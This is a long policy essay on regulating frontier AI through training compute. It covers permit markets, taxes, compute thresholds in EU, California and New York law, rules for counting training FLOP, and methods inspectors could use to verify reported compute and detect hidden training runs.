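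A price ceiling is a sensible safety valve when harm grows steadily, but if the danger begins at some level of capability, the ceiling removes the limit just when the pressure to train is greatest. The carbon market of the north-eastern US states partly solves this problem by selling only a limited number of extra allowances at the trigger price. If the AI regulator reserved ten extra permits to sell this way, the total could never exceed 30, though the price could rise above $500 million.

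### What the proposed taxes would charge for

Most proposals would tax something easier to measure than FLOP. Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin, economists at the International Monetary Fund, proposed in 2024 that data centres pay 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, or 5.2 cents if the tax also covered the health effects of local air pollution. They estimated that the tax could raise up to $18 billion a year worldwide.

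A tax at this level would hardly affect the decision to train a model. Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP of training would take about 420 million H100-hours at a third of full speed. If each chip and its cooling drew one kilowatt, the tax would come to about $13 million at the lower rate and $22 million at the higher one. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost around $830 million. The tax may work well for its intended purpose, paying for pollution from power stations, but it would add less than 3 per cent to the cost of the run.

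A token tax applies to the use of AI models. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge business customers by the token. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, to replace some of the revenue that governments will lose if AI takes over paid work. At the paper's illustrative rate of 10 per cent, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without data centres would benefit too.

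Tokens are not a standard unit. Two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Irwin and colleagues would therefore set separate rates for different families of models. They would have cloud companies check the token counts from outside, fall back on average usage if that failed, and inspect the model's internal workings as a last resort. Taxing a percentage of the bill avoids part of the problem, because the rate is the same however many tokens a dollar buys. But the tax then depends on a model's price rather than its compute or risk, so the tax on a dangerous model sold at a low price would be very small.

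Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also favour taxing AI services when consumers buy them, through ordinary value added or sales taxes with exemptions for businesses. They don't propose a special rate for tokens. They oppose taxing compute itself for now, and compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Their longer paper bases this on the standard economic result that taxing the machines firms use in production makes the whole economy less productive, so governments do better to raise revenue by taxing final consumption. They therefore treat a compute tax as a second choice for now, useful if something limits how far governments can tax consumption. A compute tax could become more important if AI systems came to own much of the economy and reinvested nearly everything they produced, since there would be little human consumption to tax.

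Their argument is about raising revenue, and it supports the opposite conclusion if the aim is safety. They want to avoid reducing investment in compute, which is what a safety tax is meant to do. The token tax they prefer is designed not to tax training. It would also miss a company that used its best model only for its own research, because that company would sell no tokens.

American politicians have so far concentrated on revenue and electricity. According to Faivre and Cen, Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes data centres' energy use into account. Virginia's legislature has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity consumption.

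Faivre and Cen argue more broadly that tax offices already know how to assess, collect and audit, so a tax could start sooner than a new regulatory system. The revenue could also pay for the inspectors and testing that other AI rules need. They acknowledge two weaknesses that matter a great deal for dangerous models. Companies may treat the tax as a fee and carry on as long as the work is profitable. A tax that corrects for harm should also equal the expected harm, which is often hard to estimate.

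For catastrophic risk, the range of possible tax rates is very wide. If a training run adds a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the right tax on that run is $1 billion. If it adds a one in a million chance, the right tax is $10 million. Nobody currently knows which figure is closer to the truth. A regulator choosing a cap would need the same kind of estimate, so this uncertainty isn't a reason to prefer permits. It does help explain why governments have turned to rules.

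### Laws that use compute as a trigger

A rule needs a way to identify the models it covers, ideally before developers build them. Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but they often learn what it can do only after training it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a high threshold spares universities and small companies, because few can afford that much compute.

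The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's.

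| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Size of company | Any | Fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
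| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

None of these laws limits the number or size of the large models companies may train. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on more duties but can then train another model ten times the size. The thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute.

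### Why compute should not decide what is acceptable

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) think the EU is right to use compute as a first filter. They object to using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because it is a "very imperfect proxy for risk". More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model tends to be riskier, but both relationships are imprecise. Compute also doesn't measure how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, or how well prepared society is, all of which affect the risk.

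Other industries set limits on the risk itself. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable if the yearly chance of death is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues want AI regulators to work towards such limits. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they recommend that developers base most decisions on tests of what a model can do, and use the risk limits to help decide which test results should trigger stronger safeguards.

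A compute permit would do what they advise against. In a simple permit market, whether a developer may train a model depends only on whether it holds enough permits, so the number of FLOP decides the matter instead of prompting a closer look.

Under approval regulation, an official makes that decision. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a scheme in which a developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above a compute threshold. The developer's application would have to describe the model, predict how the model's abilities will develop during training, and show that safety and security measures are in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after it had passed every test.

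The model for this is the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. *Certified Safe* cites just two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 until the time of writing. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the agency had certified. AI also lacks aviation's decades of accident data. *Certified Safe* lists deciding on the requirements, and finding reliable experiments to test them, among its proposal's main unsolved problems.

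Approval suits the small number of large training runs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects only five to ten companies to be able to carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each, which would mean five to 20 decisions a year. A regulator could study every one, whereas the EU's carbon market covers thousands of plants and leaves each to decide how to cut its emissions. Belfield would begin with notification and risk assessment, move to approval as risks grew, and let only companies that accepted oversight buy large quantities of advanced chips.

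### Regulating the company

All these schemes still start from a model and the compute used to train it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the law should instead apply to large AI developers as companies.

Their first complaint is that a threshold based on training compute misses important models. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, was much smaller than the leading models that year but beat many of them at mathematics and coding because it was trained to reason at length before answering. It was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold. A developer can also have hundreds of small models work together on a task, and the group may be more dangerous than a single large model that the law covers.

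They also describe risks that no list of models would reveal. A foreign government might steal a powerful new algorithm that a company failed to protect. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's models safe. Or a company might have one model that can act on its own but knows little about biology, and a weaker one that knows how to make a pathogen. The two could be dangerous together even if each passed its own safety test.

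The precedent is American banking law, which supervises a bank as a whole because its products change constantly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve a medicine once, since it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because they keep changing their models after release and use them internally.

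Their sample wording would apply the law to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. OpenAI would have qualified in 2024 on its $5 billion of R&D compute alone. The law could then require a covered company to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, without anyone having to decide whether an update counted as a new model.

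A company might try to split its research among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already treat related firms as one in banking and labour law, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They have less to say about a developer that spends $900 million, or about what happens when much smaller companies can build dangerous models. They admit they have no very good answer to the latter beyond making society more resilient.

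California's law already combines the two approaches, because its full set of duties applies only to developers that have both trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and earned more than $500 million in a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested such hybrids as a sensible intermediate step.

### What a buyer could get past

Unlike these rules, tradable permits would limit total compute and put a price on each run, and auctioning them would raise money. The drawback is that a developer can exceed its own allocation by buying more permits. Suppose two developers each hold permits for 5×10^26 FLOP. One finds a flaw in its safety measures, postpones training and sells its permits to the other, which is less careful about safety and trains a single model with 10^27 FLOP. The total stays within the cap, but the trade has moved compute to the less careful company and produced a larger model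 than either could have trained with its own permits. Under approval regulation, that company would have had to satisfy the regulator, however much it was willing to pay. Christoph's plan to demand fewer permits from developers with better safeguards would make carelessness more expensive, but a rich enough company could still buy the extra permits.

A government could require AI companies to hold tradable permits and also get safety approval. American power stations that bought sulphur dioxide allowances still had to obey limits that protected local air quality. Similarly, safety rules would determine which AI models a company may train, and permits would limit the total amount of training.

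Such a limit is useful if models that pass their tests can still do harm together, for instance because they appear faster than anyone can study or adapt to them. If the danger comes only from individual models that would fail a good test, a permit market on top of the approvals would raise revenue but add little safety.

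## What would count as training compute

A developer has to report a figure for its training compute, whether that compute triggers a legal duty or uses up a permit. Suppose an honest developer is about to train a language model that will apply 4×10^11 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to each token and read 2×10^13 tokens of text. The regulator wants to know how many FLOP the training will take.

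### Two ways to count one run

The developer can start from the model. To predict the next token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so the total is six per parameter for every token:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

That gives 6 × 4×10^11 × 2×10^13 = 4.8×10^25 FLOP. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. If this model had 2×10^12 parameters in total, a developer who used the total would report five times the correct figure.

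The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is well below 100 per cent because they often wait for data. With 25,000 chips, a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, 35 per cent utilisation and 63 days of training, the total is again about 4.8×10^25 FLOP.

The match depends on the 35 per cent utilisation figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. A developer that fills in the form before training has to forecast its utilisation. At 30 per cent the same run comes to 4.1×10^25 FLOP, and at 45 per cent it comes to 6.1×10^25, half as much again. By comparison, a large gas plant in the EU carbon market has to determine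 its fuel use to within 1.5 per cent.

The developer knows its utilisation after the run, but that figure may not provide an independent check on the compute estimate. Companies commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token should need, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. If the developer puts that figure into the hardware formula, the chips and their speed cancel out, leaving the other method's formula, six times parameters times tokens. Comparing the two methods is a real check only if utilisation is measured another way, such as with counters on the chips.

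For the 23 models with enough published detail to apply both methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and use an average, but their main text recommends the geometric mean and their annex recommends the harmonic mean. When the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice of mean changes the result by 1.4 per cent, which is nearly the whole tolerance for the gas plant.

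The first formula is also approximate, because it leaves out part of the work of relating each token to the others in a long text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25.

### The EU's form

The EU has the most detailed official rules for counting training compute. The European Commission published them in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain the AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

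In an annex, the European Commission (2025) defines training compute in two ways. For ordinary models, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, it is the cumulative amount, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Developers should estimate the cumulative amount before the main run and track it for as long as they develop the model.

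They may use either method. They report the result to two significant figures, and it has to be accurate, in their own best judgement, to within 30 per cent. In the example, a report of 4.8×10^25 would be acceptable if the true figure were between 3.4×10^25 and 6.2×10^25. With the same tolerance, the bill for the gas plant in the earlier example could be wrong by €13.6 million instead of €680,000.

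An error of 30 per cent is reasonable for a threshold, because it can change the legal result only if a developer reports between about 0.8 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP.

Since July 2025 the dispute has been about where to set the threshold. The Commission had already raised a lower threshold, at which a model counts as general-purpose, from 10^22 FLOP in the consultation draft (Orrick's *EU Commission*, 2025) to 10^23 in the final version. In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from July,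 lists no amendments to the AI Act's counting rules.

Developers have more reason to take the form seriously now that the Commission can fine them. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Work before and after the main run

The 4.8×10^25 FLOP in the example covers only pre-training, the long run in which the model learns to predict text. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published estimates usually cover only this stage. The developer still has several other kinds of work to account for.

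After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 10^13 tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 0.8×10^25 FLOP. Training on the selected attempts takes 0.24×10^25 FLOP. Counting only the compute used to update parameters would leave out most of the total.

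Generating training data can take far more compute than learning from it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. They would count the search as training compute because it produced data that depended on the model's state at the time.

The Commission doesn't name reinforcement learning in its counting rules, but its general rule seems to cover the compute a model uses to generate attempts during that training. The Commission explicitly excludes the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts. It doesn't mention the compute used to run the scoring model, but the general rule seems to cover that too.

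Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Suppose an earlier model of the same size generated another 10^13 tokens, and the developer kept a tenth of them for pre-training. The Commission counts the compute used to generate all the tokens, including the discarded nine tenths, so this adds 0.8×10^25 FLOP. But it counts none of this compute if the data is publicly accessible, because such text may be impossible to distinguish from the rest of the internet. The developer could therefore reduce its total by 0.8×10^25 FLOP by putting the data online.

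Erben and colleagues would not count any of the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because a company that buys such data may be unable to find out how much compute went into it. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, contains the output of 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute. They also think the rule shouldn't treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. However, the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission had little room to follow this advice.

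The largest exclusion is for experiments. The Commission doesn't count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or failed attempts to generate data. Tests of the finished model don't count either. Denain and Wu estimate that only a small share of R&D compute spending goes to final runs, so the excluded compute can be several times larger than the reported run.

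This exclusion exists because one experiment can improve many later models, and nobody can say what share belongs to each. But it depends on whether a person or a program uses the results. If an engineer reads the results of a hundred trial runs and chooses the settings for the final one, the trials don't count, but they arguably do if a program reads them and makes the same choice. A company might then ask an engineer to approve the program's choice, and it would be hard to say whether the approval had changed anything.

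### Models made from other models

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, which lets it perform much better than expected from its own training compute. During the 2025 consultation, the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe complained that it was unclear to what extent distillation counted. Its example was Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model whose purpose was to train smaller ones.

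The Commission excluded the compute used to train the larger model. But it also wrote that whatever a company develops from a large pre-training run is still the same model, and it mentioned distillation as one reason models are hard to tell apart. Under that reading, the large model's compute would count toward the small one's total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reads the guidelines that way and predicts that a smaller version will be covered whenever the original was. The list of exclusions implies the opposite, and the compute counted under the two readings could differ by a factor of ten or more.

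The rule for combined models is clearer. A developer that merges the parameters of existing models, or starts from them, has to add the compute that went into them. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, built into one larger network, count as 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, or 10^25, because they doubt that the combination can do much more than its parts. They admit that a company could exploit this by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models.

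A company that fine-tunes another company's model normally takes on none of the original developer's duties. It becomes responsible for a new model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. By the Commission's count, the model in the example took 6.6×10^25 FLOP to train, so the limit is 2.2×10^25 FLOP. Three companies could each use 2×10^25 FLOP to improve it without crossing the limit, even though their combined total would be nearly as much as the original training.

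If the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. The same 2×10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning would then make the company responsible. California's vetoed 2024 bill had a simpler rule, a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning.

### When one operation is smaller than another

Chips can do arithmetic with 32, 16, 8 or fewer binary digits per number, and each halving of this precision roughly doubles the number of operations per second. Erben and colleagues found only marginal differences in quality between models trained with the same FLOP at different precisions. The Commission therefore counts every operation equally. If the example run switched from 16 to 8 digits at the same utilisation, it would finish in about half the time and the count would stay the same. The developer must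 use the higher peak speed in the hardware formula, or it will report half the true figure.

This rule is harder to apply to more radical designs. BitNet, a network that stores each parameter in roughly one binary digit, replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the first formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a network, which would reduce the example from 4.8×10^25 to 1.3×10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. But they derive the 0.16 from energy savings. The number of operations would fall much less, because the additions remain. If the chip did those additions with whole numbers, a literal reader could argue that they were not floating-point operations.

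### Counting everything that led to an output

Companies can exploit exclusions, so one alternative is to have almost none. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, sets out such a method in the technical appendixes to the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*.

Aguirre defines the "compute causal graph" of a single AI model output as all the earlier computations that could have changed it. These include running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another model wrote some of that data, that model's training counts too, as does the training of any model it learned from. The chain stops where a person has significantly changed the material. Computations count if there is doubt about whether they mattered.

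A distilled model's total therefore includes all the compute of the model it imitates. Trial runs that people have rejected still don't count, so this method also depends on whether a person or a program chose among the runs. Aguirre wants to ban any model whose total exceeds 10^27 FLOP and separately limit how fast models run.

The table shows four ways of counting the same model's training compute. It assumes that the model that generated the synthetic data took 3×10^25 FLOP to train and the rejected trial runs took 10×10^25 FLOP.

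| Work, in units of 10^25 FLOP | Amount | Updates only | Commission's cumulative count | Erben and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training on selected attempts | 0.24 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing the attempts | 0.8 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing synthetic data | 0.8 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Training the model that wrote it | 3 | no | no | no | yes |
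| Trial runs rejected by people | 10 | no | no | no | no |
| Total | | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 9.6 |

Aguirre's method is hard to apply in practice to models trained on the public internet, which now contains a great deal of text that people have copied unchanged from chatbots. A model that learns from this text has the training of all those chatbots in its causal history. The Commission avoids this problem by exempting public data, but this creates the loophole described above.

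This way of counting would also cause a problem for a permit market. If the model that took 3×10^25 FLOP generated training data for five successors, each successor's count would include the full 3×10^25. Their developers would need permits for 15×10^25 FLOP on top of the permits for the original run, even though the chips did that work only once. The Commission's rule for combined models has the same effect on a smaller scale. The repeated counting is harmless when the question is how capable one model may be, since each successor did benefit from all the earlier work. But a cap limits a total, and a total is meaningless if it can include the same operation six times. A permit scheme would have to require permits for each operation once, when the chip performs it, and give up on measuring everything that went into a model.

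### What a permit needs and a threshold does not

Under the laws now in force, the choice between the four counts would make no difference to this model. All four totals lie between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, above the EU's threshold and below those of California and New York. In a permit market, the developer would pay about $50 million under the narrowest count and $96 million under the broadest, at the earlier example's ceiling price of $500 million for a run the size of Grok 4's. The 30 per cent tolerance would be worth another $20 million under the Commission's count.

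A regulator can settle many of these questions by choosing an answer. It can rule that all precisions count equally, that discarded samples count and that training a scoring model doesn't. The answer may be somewhat arbitrary, as long as every company uses it. The EU makes this kind of choice for carbon when it counts emissions from qualifying biomass as zero.

The law could remove most of the measurement error from pre-training by defining training compute, for permit purposes, as six times the number of model parameters multiplied by the number of tokens used in training. Developers know both numbers exactly, so two developers with the same model and data would always get the same result, regardless of how many operations their chips had actually performed.

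However, a formula written for today's networks gives developers a reason to design networks that it undercounts. Only companies near the line gain from this under a threshold, whereas under a permit scheme every company saves money on every FLOP it can move into an exempt category. The regulator would have to keep revising the formula, and each revision would change what existing permits were worth. If the regulator switched from the Commission's count to Aguirre's, the model in the example would need 45 per cent more permits for the same work.

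Other questions can't be settled by a rule alone because the answer depends on facts inside the company. A rule can exempt exploratory runs, but someone still has to decide whether a particular run was exploratory or whether its results went into the final model. With a threshold, officials have to look into this only for the few models near the line. But a permit market needs one definite figure for every run that the buyer and seller of a permit can rely on.

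## Whether reported compute can be checked

The developer in the last example trained its model on 25,000 chips for 63 days. If it needs a permit for every FLOP, it saves money by underreporting, so an inspector has to check its figure against evidence that the developer doesn't control. No government can do this yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU and the United States both based their thresholds on self-reported figures, and that neither set up an independent technical check.

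The inspector does have some advantages. A cluster of 25,000 chips, drawing about a kilowatt each, needs as much electricity as some 20,000 American homes. The chips cost $850 million at the H100's release price. Very few companies make such chips, and if the developer rents them, the cloud company records the hours it sells.

Reported compute is hard to check because a large developer uses its chips for many things. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and a training run takes up 4.3 per cent of their time over a year. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other work. An inspector who accounted for 95 per cent of the chip-hours could still miss a second run of the same size.

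Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks for inspectors: checking that the declared work is what the developer says it is, and checking that the chips did no undeclared work. A developer that wants to save on permits gains most by leaving work out of its declaration, which is harder to detect than misdescribing declared work.

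### Finding the chips

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to large customers. Others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few big distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. Sales records are easy to follow for Nvidia's own sales but become hard to follow by the time chips reach small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assessed ten ways of tracking exported chips and their users. It rated document checks at the lowest of three levels of effectiveness because buyers can forge papers or hide behind other companies.

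Site inspections got the highest mark. Inspectors can count the working chips in a building on a given day, provided they test them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with serial-number stickers in place of the missing machines, and one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

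Signed replies from chips can also help show where the chips are. Each advanced AI chip holds a secret key that it can use to sign a reply to a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia is developing software based on this principle, and a bill that passed a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2026 would require location checks on exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method doesn't work while a chip sits in a warehouse, and someone who controls the network can distort the delays.

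A cheaper form of inspection would be to pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy. Data centres already swap out failed chips, so Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 undetected. If those were all as fast as H100s and ran at 35 per cent of peak speed, they could perform about 3.3×10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for six runs the size of Grok 4's. Many of the missing chips would be older and slower, and no single owner is likely to hold them all. But 10,000 H100s could complete the example run in about five months. Between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, according to an estimate that Longterm Wiki attributes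 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### Hidden and scattered sites

Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to declared sites in its early years, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme around 1990.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre that nobody has declared. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) examined images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis. At a resolution of half a metre, analysts can identify data halls, substations, backup generators and cooling towers, follow construction over time and roughly estimate a site's capacity. The images also contradicted some company announcements. They can't show how many chips are inside or what the chips are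 doing. FAS concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings. The 25,000 chips in the example would fall below that range, because they need only about 25 megawatts, or somewhat more with cooling.

Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work among their six layers of verification because people who work at a hidden site may talk about it. The other three layers are security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and physical sensors such as power meters. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose a small group of loyal staff.

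A developer could also divide one training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that groups of about 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten. If Grok 4 represents the frontier, that is 5×10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. A state that owned its sites and the cables between them might manage a much larger run.

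Scher and Thiergart see promise in limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. Chips training a model across different sites have to keep exchanging updates to it. For the example model, with 4×10^11 parameters at two bytes each, a full update is 800 gigabytes and would take about 18 hours to send over a link limited to 100 megabits per second. A text answer of a few kilobytes would take less than a thousandth of a second. Developers can compress updates and send them less often, so the limit would slow this training but not prevent it.

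### What bills and power meters show

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud companies' billing records as usable today because the companies already keep them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies use the hardware formula to calculate each large customer's FLOP and report the total twice a year.

A bill proves the number of chip-hours, 37.8 million in the example, but not the utilisation. Utilisation typically ranges from 20 to 60 per cent, so those hours could represent between 2.7 and 8.2×10^25 FLOP. A customer can also rent from several companies, so someone would have to add up the records from each. If the developer runs its own cloud business, as Google does, its internal accounts are no more independent than its own report.

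A power meter could help an inspector check reported compute, because every operation uses energy, but it could still miss hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computing an inspector could rule out with a perfectly accurate meter. They measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that, even in a single number format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending partly on the numbers the chip multiplied. An operator could therefore do its declared work with low-energy operations, let the inspector assume that it took more energy, and use the difference for hidden work.

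Let h be the share of a chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. The hidden work, as a multiple of the chip's full capacity, can't exceed either of these limits:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.51 is the lowest energy use they measured for a hidden operation, and the 0.26 is an allowance for uncertainty about the power a chip draws when it isn't computing. The time limit includes a factor of 2 because hidden work could use a faster number format. The worst case for the inspector is h = 0.42, where both limits come to about 1.16. A chip that declared 42 per cent of its capacity might have done nearly four times that much work without producing an unusual meter reading.

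This is an upper limit that real schedules may never reach. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues declared work equal to about 22 per cent of a chip's capacity and hid another 41 per cent, while using the same energy as an honest run. The limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34 if the inspector re-runs the declared work to measure how much energy it should have taken, and to 0.059 under further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power. But the inspector must also know the chip's clock speed, and no method of observing it from outside is ready. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. An operator burning gas has far less room to hide emissions, because the emission factor of gas is nearly constant.

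### Telling training from inference

If only training requires permits, even an exact count of operations wouldn't be enough to work out how many a developer owes, because it wouldn't show which operations were training. Several experiments in 2026 tried to identify training from its physical traces.

During a large training run, thousands of chips pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down, and tested it on simulated readings from a meter outside the building (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

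Other researchers measured individual chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors already built into Nvidia chips. They made 1,404 recordings on nine chip models and tested 20 families of techniques for disguising training. An operator might falsify the sensor readings, so the method depends on tamper-proof hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping the inspector's own probe around the power cables of an H200. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but gave the detector no examples of training. The detector learned what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else.

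| | Measurement | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | Detected at least 96% of runs | Best disguise escaped for a full day in 13% of runs |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% accuracy overall | Hardest disguise detected 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
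| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | Flagged at least 99.9% of recordings | Detected all 188 hidden episodes |

Disguising a run is also expensive. The disguise that worked best against the site meter required 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result. At $2 per chip-hour, that would add about $70 million to the cost of the example run, while permits for its 4.8×10^25 FLOP would cost $48 million at the earlier ceiling price. A company would lose money by hiding the run, but a government that wanted a secret model might do it anyway.

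These results come from simulations and small experiments, and checking a real data centre would be harder. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 25,000 chips would produce about 2,800 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any of them. The detector also failed without warning when Kimpson mixed a little training into the recordings used to teach it what was normal. The program for the site meter detects a regular rhythm that some other kinds of computing also produce.

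A further problem for a permit scheme is that some inference counts towards training compute under the Commission's rules. This includes the inference a model does when it writes attempts for reinforcement learning or generates synthetic data. In the example, these two uses made up 1.6×10^25 of the 6.6×10^25 FLOP, so a perfect detector of training would have missed about a quarter of the total.

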